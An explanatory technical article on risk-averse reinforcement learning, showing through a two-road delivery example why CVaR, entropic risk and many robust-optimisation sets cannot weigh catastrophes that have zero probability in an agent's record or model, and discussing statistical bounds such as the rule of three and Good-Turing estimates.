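# Why risk-averse agents cannot weigh catastrophes absent from their experience or model

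## Risk-averse learning and the ways a catastrophe can be missing

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The usual goal is the highest average reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that gives extra weight to bad results. This appeals to engineers in fields such as driving, robotic surgery and finance, where one failure can outweigh many successes. The program calculates the measure from a distribution of results, which it takes from its records or from a model of the world. A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that the program cannot recover from it or make up for it later. It may be missing from both the records and the model, in which case the extra weight on bad results does not apply to it.

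### Agents, returns and two roads

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. The program is called an agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its policy. The environment responds with an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the cycle repeats. The agent receives a reward at each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one complete run, called an episode or trajectory.

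A policy's return usually varies from run to run, because traffic, weather and other people vary, so the policy has a distribution of returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only the mean of that distribution. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) study the whole distribution in their textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) give methods for optimising summaries of the distribution, including the mean. A tail-weighted objective is a summary that gives the worst returns more weight than the mean does.

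Suppose a delivery agent can choose between two roads. The shortcut gives a reward of 10, but with probability 1/1,000 the trip ends in a crash with a reward of −10,000. The detour always gives a reward of 5. The agent has records of 500 trips on the shortcut and 50,000 on the detour, none of which ended in a crash.

The shortcut's true mean is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −0.01, and the detour's is 5. So even a risk-neutral agent would take the detour if it knew the true probability of a crash.

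### Value at risk and CVaR

Banks had a measure for bad outcomes long before the designers of learning agents needed one. Value at risk at level α is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If $F(z)$ is the probability that the return $R$ is $z$ or less, then in the form that *Return Capping* (2025), a paper on training risk-averse agents, uses,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

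At α = 1%, the shortcut's value at risk is 10, because crashes make up only 0.1% of trips and the edge of the worst 1% lies among the ordinary trips. The crash has no effect on this figure, even though the calculation used the true distribution. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected to value at risk for this reason, since it marks where the worst cases begin but doesn't measure how bad they are.

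Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs the fault by averaging over the whole of the worst fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du.$$

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and smaller values of α make the agent more averse to risk. (Finance also knows CVaR as expected shortfall, usually with the sign turned round so that losses are positive.) On the shortcut, the worst 1% of trips consists of the crashes, which fill 0.1%, and ordinary trips, which fill the other 0.9%. The true CVaR is therefore

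$$\frac{0.001 \times (-10{,}000) + 0.009 \times 10}{0.01} = -991.$$

Many papers use a shorter formula, the mean return given that the return is at or below the value at risk. It agrees with the integral when returns vary continuously, but it is wrong for discrete outcomes like these. Every trip on the shortcut returns 10 or less, so the shorter formula averages all of them and gives −0.01. Acerbi and Tasche traced the error to the condition including too many ordinary outcomes, and gave a correction that removes the excess.

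### What the agent computes from its record

An agent rarely has the true distribution, so it estimates CVaR from episodes. The usual method is to sort the $N$ sampled returns from worst to best, $R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots \le R_{(N)}$, and average the worst $\alpha N$ of them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} R_{(i)},$$

with rounding where αN is not a whole number. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual range of α at 0.01 to 0.05. At those levels very few episodes count. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe the waste in training: the standard algorithm updates the policy on the worst αN trajectories and discards the rest.

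With 500 shortcut trips and α = 1%, the estimate is the average of the five worst. Each of the five paid 10.

| Level α | Shortcut, true CVaR | Shortcut, estimated from the record | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | −0.01 | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | −190.2 | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | −991 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1% | −10,000 | 10 | 5 |

The agent takes the shortcut, and increasing its risk aversion makes no difference, because every trip on record went equally well. As α shrinks, the value in the true column falls from −0.01 to −10,000, while the value in the estimated column stays the same.

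If trips are independent, the probability of 500 without a crash is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the agent has not been especially lucky. There is a 30% chance of exactly one crash, in which case the five worst trips would have averaged −1,992, about twice as bad as the true value of −991. With a sample of this size, the estimate can be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic, but it cannot be close to the true value.

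This happens because 500 draws are too few for an event of probability 1/1,000, not because the formula is defective. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the average of the worst share of a sample converges to the true CVaR with probability 1 as the sample grows, if the draws are independent and come from the distribution in question.

One statistical way to estimate extreme losses is to fit a curve to the moderately bad ones and extrapolate. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this method, which helped its agents in simulated financial hedging. But the fitting formulas divide by the variance of the losses beyond a chosen threshold. On the shortcut, where all 500 trips yielded exactly 10, that variance is zero, so the curve cannot be fitted. Even if the amounts varied somewhat, extrapolating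 would assume that a crash is a more extreme version of a slow trip, and there is little reason to expect that.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this failure in a simulated car that planned its route from a fixed set of data, facing a choice like the one between the two roads. The direct road took 8 steps and passed through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it crashed. A safe detour took 26 steps. The data covered every safe cell 1,000 times but each hazard cell only between 1 and 50 times, depending on the trial. One planner optimised CVaR at the 10% level, treating the crash frequencies in the data as the true probabilities. When the data contained no crashes, it estimated the crash probability as zero and drove straight into the hazard. The direct road had a higher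 expected reward (20.4 against 14), so only risk aversion could have kept the planner off it. The error is worse on the delivery agent's shortcut, because there the detour is better even on average.

### Three distributions

At least three distributions of returns are relevant to a risk-averse agent, though discussions often refer only to "the distribution". The true distribution is the one from which the environment produces returns, and Murphy notes that the agent usually does not know it. The sampled distribution is the tally of returns in the record. The model distribution is the one the agent uses to plan, which may be the tally itself, a curve fitted to the tally, or the output of a simulator written before any trip took place.

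CVaR can be computed for any of the three distributions, and the result is −991 or 10 depending on which one is used. CVaR in effect reweights the outcomes in a distribution's support, the set of outcomes with positive probability, and adds none, so it can account for a rare disaster only if the support includes it. The true support of the shortcut's return contains 10 and −10,000, but the sampled support contains only 10. A model's support can be wider than the sampled one, if for instance its designer reserved some probability for endings that nobody has yet seen, or it can be just as narrow.

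A model can also be wrong for different reasons. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish the best conceivable predictor, the best predictor within the class of models the designer chose, and the predictor the learner arrives at from its data. More data helps close the gap between the last two. If the whole class leaves out crashes, more data of the same kind does not narrow the gap between the best predictor in the class and the best conceivable one.

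### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that remains in the world even when the probabilities are known, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities, which more data can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the two by asking whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone might give fifty-fifty odds in both cases, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, whereas they can't find out the result of the toss in advance.

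An agent that knows the shortcut's crash probability is 1/1,000 faces only aleatoric uncertainty, which CVaR handles well. An agent that has taken the shortcut 500 times without a crash does not know whether the probability is 1/1,000, 1/100,000 or zero. This uncertainty is epistemic, and CVaR computed from a single estimated distribution does not account for it. Löhr and colleagues base their method on this distinction. They use CVaR to guard against bad outcomes once a distribution is fixed, so something else has to represent doubt about the distribution.

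Young (2026) concludes in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data can reduce an uncertainty depends on how the data are gathered. In Young's example, all the training data come from site A, where outcomes are fair coin flips, but the agent must predict an outcome at site B, where a hidden fact determines it. No amount of data from A changes the uncertainty about B, while one observation at B removes it.

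The delivery agent's records show why this matters. Its log contains 50,500 trips without a crash, which looks like a great deal of evidence of safety, but 99% of those trips took place on the detour. Unless something links the hazards of the two roads, they have no bearing on the shortcut. (A single trip on the shortcut would not settle the matter as it does in Young's construction, since 999 trips in 1,000 end well there too.)

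The technical literature uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that existing discussions are incoherent because they try to fit many distinct quantities into two categories. For example, one of Greenberg and colleagues' test environments is a maze in which a guard appears on the short path in 20% of episodes and demands a payment. They call this variation epistemic, but under the definitions above it is aleatoric, because the guard appears at a fixed rate.

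### Unsampled, excluded and unrepresented catastrophes

An unsampled catastrophe is one that the agent can represent but that has not occurred in its data. A family that has never had a kitchen fire still knows what one is, and buys a smoke alarm. The crash on the shortcut is unsampled for any agent whose model includes a crash as a possible outcome of a trip. Whether it affects the agent's choice depends on how much probability the model assigns to outcomes that have not yet occurred, and statistical bounds can limit how large that probability may be after 500 trips without a crash.

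An excluded catastrophe is one that the agent can represent but that has probability zero in its prior (the probabilities it starts with, before any data) or its model. A traveller may know what a cancelled train is and still plan the evening as if the last train home were certain to run. Designers can exclude an outcome on purpose to keep a model simple. An agent can also exclude one by treating observed frequencies as probabilities, so that no crashes in 500 trips becomes a crash probability of zero, as happened with the CVaR estimate on the shortcut. The first recorded crash corrects this kind of zero, though that may be too late. A zero in a prior is harder to remove, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, and the product stays at zero after any evidence to which the model gives some probability.

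An unrepresented catastrophe is one for which the agent's model has no variable, category or hypothesis. People who bring a charcoal grill indoors on a cold night may watch carefully for sparks and smoke without ever having heard of carbon monoxide, which has no smell. They have made no judgement about how likely poisoning is. Similarly, a delivery agent that logs only each trip's duration and the toll it paid has no way to represent a crash, and would record one as a very late arrival. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how a second feature can separate cases that overlapped when the learner had only one, and they point out that adding a feature changes the learning problem itself. More trips would only add rows to the agent's two existing columns, so somebody would have to add a third column for crashes.

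## Why reweighting outcomes gives no weight to an outcome of probability zero

With 500 safe trips on record, the delivery agent valued the shortcut at 10 for every α. A short argument extends this result to any catastrophe and to a large family of risk-averse objectives:

1. The agent takes its probabilities from a single distribution $P$.
2. It scores each action by the worst average return over a set of reweightings of $P$. A reweighting multiplies the probability of each outcome by some factor and keeps the total at 1.
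3. $P$ gives the catastrophe probability zero.

The catastrophe has probability zero under every reweighting, because any factor times zero is zero. Its severity therefore cannot change the agent's choice. The delivery agent would still take the shortcut if the penalty for a crash were ten billion instead of ten thousand.

The argument is valid, so a designer who wants the agent to consider such a catastrophe has to make one of the premises false. Only the claim about reweighting needs a proof, because the everyday idea of caution doesn't imply it.

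### CVaR as a worst case over reweightings

CVaR has a dual form, which reaches the same number by another route:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] \;:\; Q \ll P,\ \frac{dQ}{dP} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_Q[R]$ is the average return the agent would get if $Q$ were the true distribution. When there are finitely many outcomes, $dQ/dP$ is the ratio of an outcome's probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P$. The symbol ≪ means that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, so every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. $Q$ may therefore exclude outcomes that are possible under $P$, but it cannot add any.

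To see why the two forms agree, imagine an adversary who picks $Q$ to make the average return as low as possible. The adversary may multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still sum to 1. If some probability sits on a good outcome while a worse one is below its cap, moving probability from the good outcome to the worse one lowers the average. So the adversary fills the worst outcome to its cap, then the next worst, and stops when the total reaches 1. The outcomes that receive probability are exactly the worst fraction α of $P$, each scaled up by 1/α, and their average is CVaR. (The last outcome may be only partly filled, which takes care of discrete cases like the shortcut.)

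At α = 1%, the adversary can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 100. Under the shortcut's true distribution, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.001 to 0.1 and leaves 0.9 on ordinary trips, which gives 0.1 × (−10,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −991, the same as the direct calculation. Under the distribution in the agent's record, the probability of a crash is 0, and it remains 0 when multiplied by 100.

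Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a "perturbation budget" and point out that multiplying likelihoods affects only events whose probability is not already zero. Making the agent more risk-averse increases the budget, but the crash has probability zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. In the limit α → 0, the budget is infinite and CVaR becomes the essential infimum, the worst return possible under $P$. Even in this limit, the delivery agent would value the shortcut at 10, the worst return in its record of that route.

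The result also holds for decisions that take many steps. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves that the CVaR of a total cost equals the worst expected cost when an adversary perturbs the probability of each transition, subject to a budget for the whole trajectory. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if the model gives probability zero to skidding off the road at one bend, every trajectory that includes the skid also has probability zero, whatever the adversary does at the other bends.

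Adding a second layer of caution of the same kind does not help either. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) considers an agent that applies CVaR at level α and also allows the true transition probabilities to exceed the model's by a factor of up to $K$. This is equivalent to ordinary CVaR at the smaller level α/K. With $K$ = 10, an agent at the 1% level behaves like one at the 0.1% level, and both assign the shortcut a value of 10.

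### Exponential risk

CVaR is not the only tail-weighted objective. Exponential risk, also called entropic risk, replaces the average return by

$$\rho_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{-\beta R}\right],$$

where a larger β means more aversion. The exponential makes large losses count enormously. With β = 0.001, the shortcut's true distribution gives about −3,136, well below its CVaR at the 1% level. But the exponential sits inside an average over $P$, so the term for a crash is its huge exponential times its probability. On the agent's record that product is zero, and the formula gives 10 for every β.

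Exponential risk is also a worst case over reweightings, with a penalty where CVaR has a cap. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the link to a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which in terms of returns amounts to

$$\rho_\beta(R) = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q, P)\right\}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of $dQ/dP$. It measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and it is infinite if $Q$ assigns positive probability to any event that has probability zero under $P$. Under the shortcut's true distribution, the minimising $Q$ raises the probability of a crash from 0.1% to about 96%. But if the true probability of a crash were zero, raising it even to one in a trillion would incur an infinite penalty.

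### Hedging against distributions near the agent's own

If $P$ is a poor estimate, the true distribution may lie outside the set of reweightings that CVaR considers, as Löhr and colleagues point out. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses this problem by choosing the set more deliberately. The set is usually a ball containing all the distributions within some distance $r$ of $P$, and the agent scores each action by its worst average return over the ball. If $P$ is estimated from a record without crashes, whether the ball contains any distribution with crashes depends on how the designer measures distance.

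One large family of distances, the φ-divergences, compares probabilities outcome by outcome:

$$D_\phi(Q,P) = \sum_i p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. For an unseen outcome, $p_i$ is zero and the ratio has no value. The convention is to count $q_i$ times the limit of $\phi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. That limit works as a price for each unit of probability that $Q$ puts on an outcome absent from $P$. If φ grows faster than a straight line, the price is infinite and no ball, however large its radius, contains the outcome.

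In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan use this limit to classify the common divergences. In their terms, a divergence can "pop" a scenario if it can raise the scenario's probability from zero, and can "suppress" a scenario if it can lower a positive probability to zero.

| Distance | φ(t) | Price of an unseen outcome | Can add outcomes | Can drop outcomes |
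|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR's cap | 0 up to 1/α, infinite beyond | infinite | no | yes |
| Kullback-Leibler | $t\log t - t + 1$ | infinite | no | yes |
| Modified chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | infinite | no | yes |
| J-divergence | $(t-1)\log t$ | infinite | no | no |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Hellinger | $(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | 1 | yes | yes |
| Burg entropy | $-\log t + t - 1$ | 1 | yes | no |
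| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2/t$ | 1 | yes | no |

The same name can refer to sets that differ in whether they can add outcomes. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) uses a set labelled only "chi-squared" that cannot add outcomes, which makes it the modified version in the table. Total variation also has two versions. Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature uses a restricted one, which keeps only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ and so cannot give weight to outcomes that have probability zero under $P$. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found the same restriction, unstated, in earlier theoretical work on robust reinforcement learning, and they drop it.

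For the delivery agent, a Kullback-Leibler ball changes nothing. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) computes the worst average over such a ball as

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{-R/\lambda}\right] - \lambda r\right\}.$$

Since every recorded trip on the shortcut returned 10, the expression in braces is 10 − λr. Its maximum is 10, at λ = 0, for any radius $r$.

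A ball that can add outcomes can give weight to one whose estimated probability is zero. In one of Love and Bayraksan's tests, a planner chose how much generating capacity to build, given six scenarios for demand and equipment. The planner had observed every scenario once except the costliest, which it had never observed. With a Burg entropy ball whose radius came from a standard 95% confidence rule, the worst distribution in the ball gave the unobserved scenario a probability of 63%.

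### Equal distrust of every road

So a total variation ball breaks the premise about reweighting, and one might expect it to send the delivery agent down the detour. Suppose the designer writes a crash, with its return of −10,000, on the agent's list of possible outcomes. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences in their probabilities, which equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0.01, the adversary moves 1% of the probability from ordinary trips to crashes. The shortcut's value falls to

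$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-10{,}000) = -90.1,$$

and the agent has finally noticed that the shortcut could end in a crash. But the detour's record is free of crashes too, and the same adversary moves 1% of its probability as well:

$$0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times (-10{,}000) = -95.05.$$

The agent takes the shortcut. The crash term is the same for both roads, so it cancels and leaves a gap of 0.99 × (10 − 5) in the shortcut's favour. A larger radius or a worse crash would therefore not change the ranking. A Burg entropy ball of the same radius moves almost the same amount of probability and gives the same ranking.

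The same cancellation occurs beyond the two-road example. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) studies a related set, in which an adversary picks the next state with probability $R$ at every step, whatever the agent has done. The best policy against this adversary is the same as the best policy in an ordinary problem with a smaller discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. The adversary always picks the worst state, which is equally bad after every action, so the only effect on the agent's choices is a lower weight on the future. Training an agent this way makes it more short-sighted, which is probably not what its designer wanted.

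The detour ranks above the shortcut only if the two roads have different possible outcomes or different radii. If the designer knows that traffic on the detour moves slowly and that a crash there would mean a loss of only 500, the detour's value under the same radius is about −0.05, far better than the shortcut's −90.1. If the possible outcomes are the same and the shortcut's radius is fixed at 0.01, the detour comes out ahead once its own radius drops below about 0.0095. The detour has a hundred times as many trips on record, so a rule that set each radius by the amount of evidence might give it a radius of 0.0001, at which its value is about 4.

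### Distances that know how far apart outcomes are

φ-divergences compare each outcome's probability with its own earlier probability and ignore how similar the outcomes are to one another. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that a Burg entropy ball will therefore shift the same amount of probability to any target, however extreme. Total variation has the same fault. If someone adds a disaster of −10,000,000 to the delivery agent's list, the shortcut's value under the total variation ball drops from about −90 to about −99,990, and the most lurid entry on the list dictates the score.

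The Wasserstein distance from $P$ to $Q$ is the least total work needed to turn $P$ into $Q$, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Moving a small amount of probability a long way can take as much work as moving a large amount a short way. Any ball of positive radius around $P$ therefore includes distributions that give positive probability to an unseen outcome, provided the outcome is on the list and lies at a finite distance from the data.

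If the distance between two trips is the difference in their returns, a ball of radius 100 lets the adversary put about 1% on the crash, and the shortcut's value falls to −90. Adding the disaster of −10,000,000 leaves the value at −90, because the radius allows a probability of only 0.001% at that distance. The detour also falls by 100, to −95, so the problem of equal distrust remains. A Wasserstein ball limits how much an absurd entry on the list can distort the score, but it doesn't identify which road is dangerous.

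A Wasserstein ball can do better when its measure of distance is informative. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, study networks whose parts rarely fail. In their small example, three nodes of a network may fail, and a planner buys capacity on the links and pays 1,000 for each unit of unmet demand. A planner who averages over past observations needs at least 1,000 of them to come within 5% of the best cost. Adding a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001, with distance measured by the number of nodes that differ in status, greatly improves the results. By this measure, one failed node is close to the ordinary state and three are far from it, so the planner hedges mainly against single failures, which spare capacity elsewhere can cover.

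In the same network, hedging against a total variation ball of any radius did no better than plain averaging, and sometimes did worse. The adversary in that ball puts all its extra probability on the worst listed state, in which all three nodes are down. Nothing gets through in that state, whatever capacity the planner has bought, so the hedge adds the same cost to every plan, as in the example of the two roads.

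Wasserstein balls are also used in policy learning outside engineering. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, Kido (2022) considers a state government deciding who should join an employment programme, using a trial from another state. Earlier robust methods assumed that the new population was absolutely continuous with respect to the old one, meaning that any result with probability zero in the trial also had probability zero in the new state. Kido drops this assumption for people's earnings but keeps it for their characteristics. If the trial included no one over 60, for example, the method does not protect against the new population including people over 60.

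### Who writes the list

Every one of these escapes depends on a list of possible outcomes and a loss for each, and the data do not supply either. The crash entered the total variation calculation because the designer wrote −10,000 into it. The general formula that Lu and colleagues prove makes the dependence plain:

$$\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\eta - V)_+\big] - r\left(\eta - \min_{s} V(s)\right)_+\right\}.$$

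$V(s)$ is the value of ending up in state $s$, and the subscript + means that negative numbers count as zero. The average is taken over states with positive probability under $P$, but the minimum is taken over every state in the problem, including those the agent has never visited.

None of these balls can include an outcome that nobody can list, though the planner need not write out every outcome by hand. Subramanyam and colleagues start from the $n$ parts of a network, let the computer form all $2^n$ combinations of failures, most of which have never happened, and use a model of the network to calculate the loss for each. This still requires somebody to name the parts. Love and Bayraksan allow scenarios to come from expert opinion as well as from data and simulation, but they advise against divergences that can add outcomes when the scenarios come only from observation and the planner has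 little theory to go on. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* treats the reward as known and fixed, so only the transitions are uncertain.

Besides naming a state, the agent has to know how bad it is. Lu and colleagues prove that trial and error in a training environment cannot always reveal this, because some states may be unreachable during training yet occur after deployment. They call this problem "the curse of support shift" and construct environments in which any learning method's total shortfall against the best robust policy grows in proportion to the number of training episodes.

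They fix this by assuming that some state has a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards are never negative. The agent then knows the minimum in the formula without having to visit that state. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) makes a similar assumption for several agents at once, where each has a set of failure states that give no reward and that it cannot leave. This assumption is reasonable for many machines, but it gives the agent the value of the worst outcome in advance.

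### Models that leave some probability everywhere

A fair objection is that $P$ may not give the catastrophe a probability of exactly zero. Tallies do, but modern agents often predict returns with neural networks, which rarely output an exact zero. A network that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of returns usually ends in a softmax, a function whose outputs are all positive. If −10,000 is on the list, the network gives it some probability ε, which CVaR can multiply by up to 1/α.

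The objection is correct, so for such a network the question is whether the crash probability is large enough to change the choice. At α = 1%, a crash probability of ε lowers the shortcut's value by about 1,001,000 × ε, so ε must exceed roughly five in a million to bring that value below the detour's 5. Training on 500 safe trips pushes ε towards zero, and its final value depends on the network's design and when training stops, not on any estimate of the road's danger. The same network also leaves some probability of a crash on the detour, and if the two probabilities are equal, the shortcut stays ahead for every ε below α. A network may well assign a higher crash probability to the road with less data, which would help, but the usual training objective does not ensure that the difference is large enough.

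Lowering α does not help the agent. It multiplies the network's smallest outputs by a larger number, and Löhr and colleagues note that single estimates are least reliable for small tail probabilities. Once α falls below the leftover probability on both roads, each road is worth −10,000 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

Networks that predict a smooth curve have a different problem because they place the extra probability close to the data. Suppose a network predicts a normal distribution for the shortcut's return, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. A return of 8 is then quite possible. The probability of −10,000 or worse is positive, but it starts with more than 21 million zeros after the decimal point, so a computer using ordinary floating-point numbers would store it as zero. Heavier tails, like those that Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit, give extreme losses more probability,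 but they too depend on the losses in the sample.

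## What a record without catastrophes can say about their probability

The delivery agent's tally gives a crash on the shortcut a probability of zero. Its 500 clean trips contain more information than that. They would be almost impossible on a road where one trip in ten ended in a crash, and unremarkable on a road where one in 1,000 did. Statisticians can calculate which crash rates a clean record makes implausible. The calculation is simplest for an ideal record, in which trips are independent, the probability of a crash never changes, and the log includes every trip, however it ended. (A log that survives only if nothing goes wrong tells its reader less.)

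### The rule of three

If each trip has crash probability $p$, the probability of $n$ clean trips in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 500 trips this is 61% when $p$ is 1/1,000 and 0.7% when $p$ is 1/100. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ that would still produce so clean a record at least 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

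For the delivery agent, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is six times the true crash rate. Lowering it to 1/1,000 would take about 3,000 trips without a crash. The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true crash rate, the bound falls below it in at most 5% of records. It does not mean that this particular road has a 95% chance of having a crash rate below 0.6%, because calculating that chance requires a prior.

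Knowing that the crash rate is below 1/1,000 is not enough to justify the shortcut, because at that rate the detour is already better. If the detour has a guaranteed value of 5, the shortcut's CVaR at level α exceeds 5 only when the crash probability is below about α/2,002. The rule of three converts this threshold into the number of crash-free trips the agent would need to have observed.

| Level α | Crash probability at which the roads are equal | Clean trips needed to bound it there |
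|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 1 in 2,002 | 6,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 40,040 | 120,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 200,200 | 600,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,002,000 | 6,000,000 |

Risk aversion made no difference to the value computed from the tally, but it does affect how much evidence the agent needs before it takes the shortcut. A more averse agent needs more, in proportion to 1/α.

Suppose the agent plans as if the upper bound were the true crash probability. The shortcut's average return is about −50. The detour's 50,000 trips without a crash give it an upper bound of 0.006%, so its average return is about 4.4, even if a crash there would also cost 10,000. The agent takes the detour because the rule of three, unlike a ball of fixed radius, allows less doubt about a road when the agent has more evidence about it.

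But the designer still has to choose to have the agent plan with the upper bound, and nothing in the record supports that choice. The crash probability that best fits a clean record is always zero, since $(1-p)^n$ is largest at $p=0$. The record limits how likely a crash can be, but it is not evidence that a crash is possible. The same 500 trips were free of meteorite strikes, so the bound for a meteorite strike is also 0.6%. An agent that planned with that probability would refuse every trip. The 0.6% covers all such events together, because none of them occurred, but the record can't be used to divide it between crashes and meteorite strikes. Bayesian methods divide it using a prior.

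### Counting miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

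Waymo, the leading driverless taxi service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the required distance. But the calculation also requires that nobody has died. A single death would raise the upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths alone.

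It does allow a similar calculation for serious crashes, those in which police recorded someone as killed or incapacitated. Waymo had none in three of its cities, so the rule of three gives an upper bound for each city.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | 95% upper bound, serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
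| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three cities have a record of zero serious crashes, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. In Los Angeles, even the upper bound on the crash rate is less than a third of the human benchmark. In Atlanta, the upper bound is above the benchmark, and human drivers crashing at the benchmark rate would cover the same distance without a serious crash about 15% of the time. Austin falls between the two. Its upper bound is just below the benchmark, but a two-sided 95% interval replaces the 3 with about 3.7, which moves the bound just above it. Across all its cities, Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, which is much stronger evidence than the Atlanta record alone.

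Waymo's miles also depart from the ideal record, because the company has expanded into new areas and changed its software while accumulating them. A learning agent has the same problem in a worse form. If it updates its policy after every batch of trips, the earlier trips count towards $n$ only to the extent that the new policy drives like the old one.

### The probability of everything not yet seen

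The rule of three bounds the probability of an event someone has named. An agent might instead want the total probability of all outcomes missing from its record, named or not, which statisticians call the missing mass. After 500 trips on the shortcut without a crash, the missing mass is 0.001, the probability of a crash.

The usual estimate of the probability that the next outcome will be new is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It is the fraction of the sample made up of outcomes that occurred exactly once. Suppose the delivery agent notes what was unusual about each trip, and 15 of its 500 trips involved something that never recurred, such as a marching band or a burst water main. The estimate is then 15/500, so about 3% of future trips should involve something new.

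To see why this works, set aside one trip and check whether its outcome appears among the other 499. It will be missing exactly when it occurred only once. The fraction of one-off outcomes is therefore the fraction of trips that would have been new to an agent that had seen all the rest. In symbols, if $G_n$ is the estimate from $n$ draws and $M_n$ is the missing mass,

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}],$$

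so the estimate is right on average for a sample one draw smaller.

Every trip on the shortcut returned 10, so no outcome occurred exactly once and the estimated probability of an unseen outcome is zero, which is too low. If one of the 500 trips had ended in a crash, the estimate would have been 0.2%, which is too high because no outcome would have remained unseen. These errors cancel on average, as the formula implies. The estimate is correct only in the 9% of possible records that contain two or more crashes, where every outcome has already been seen.

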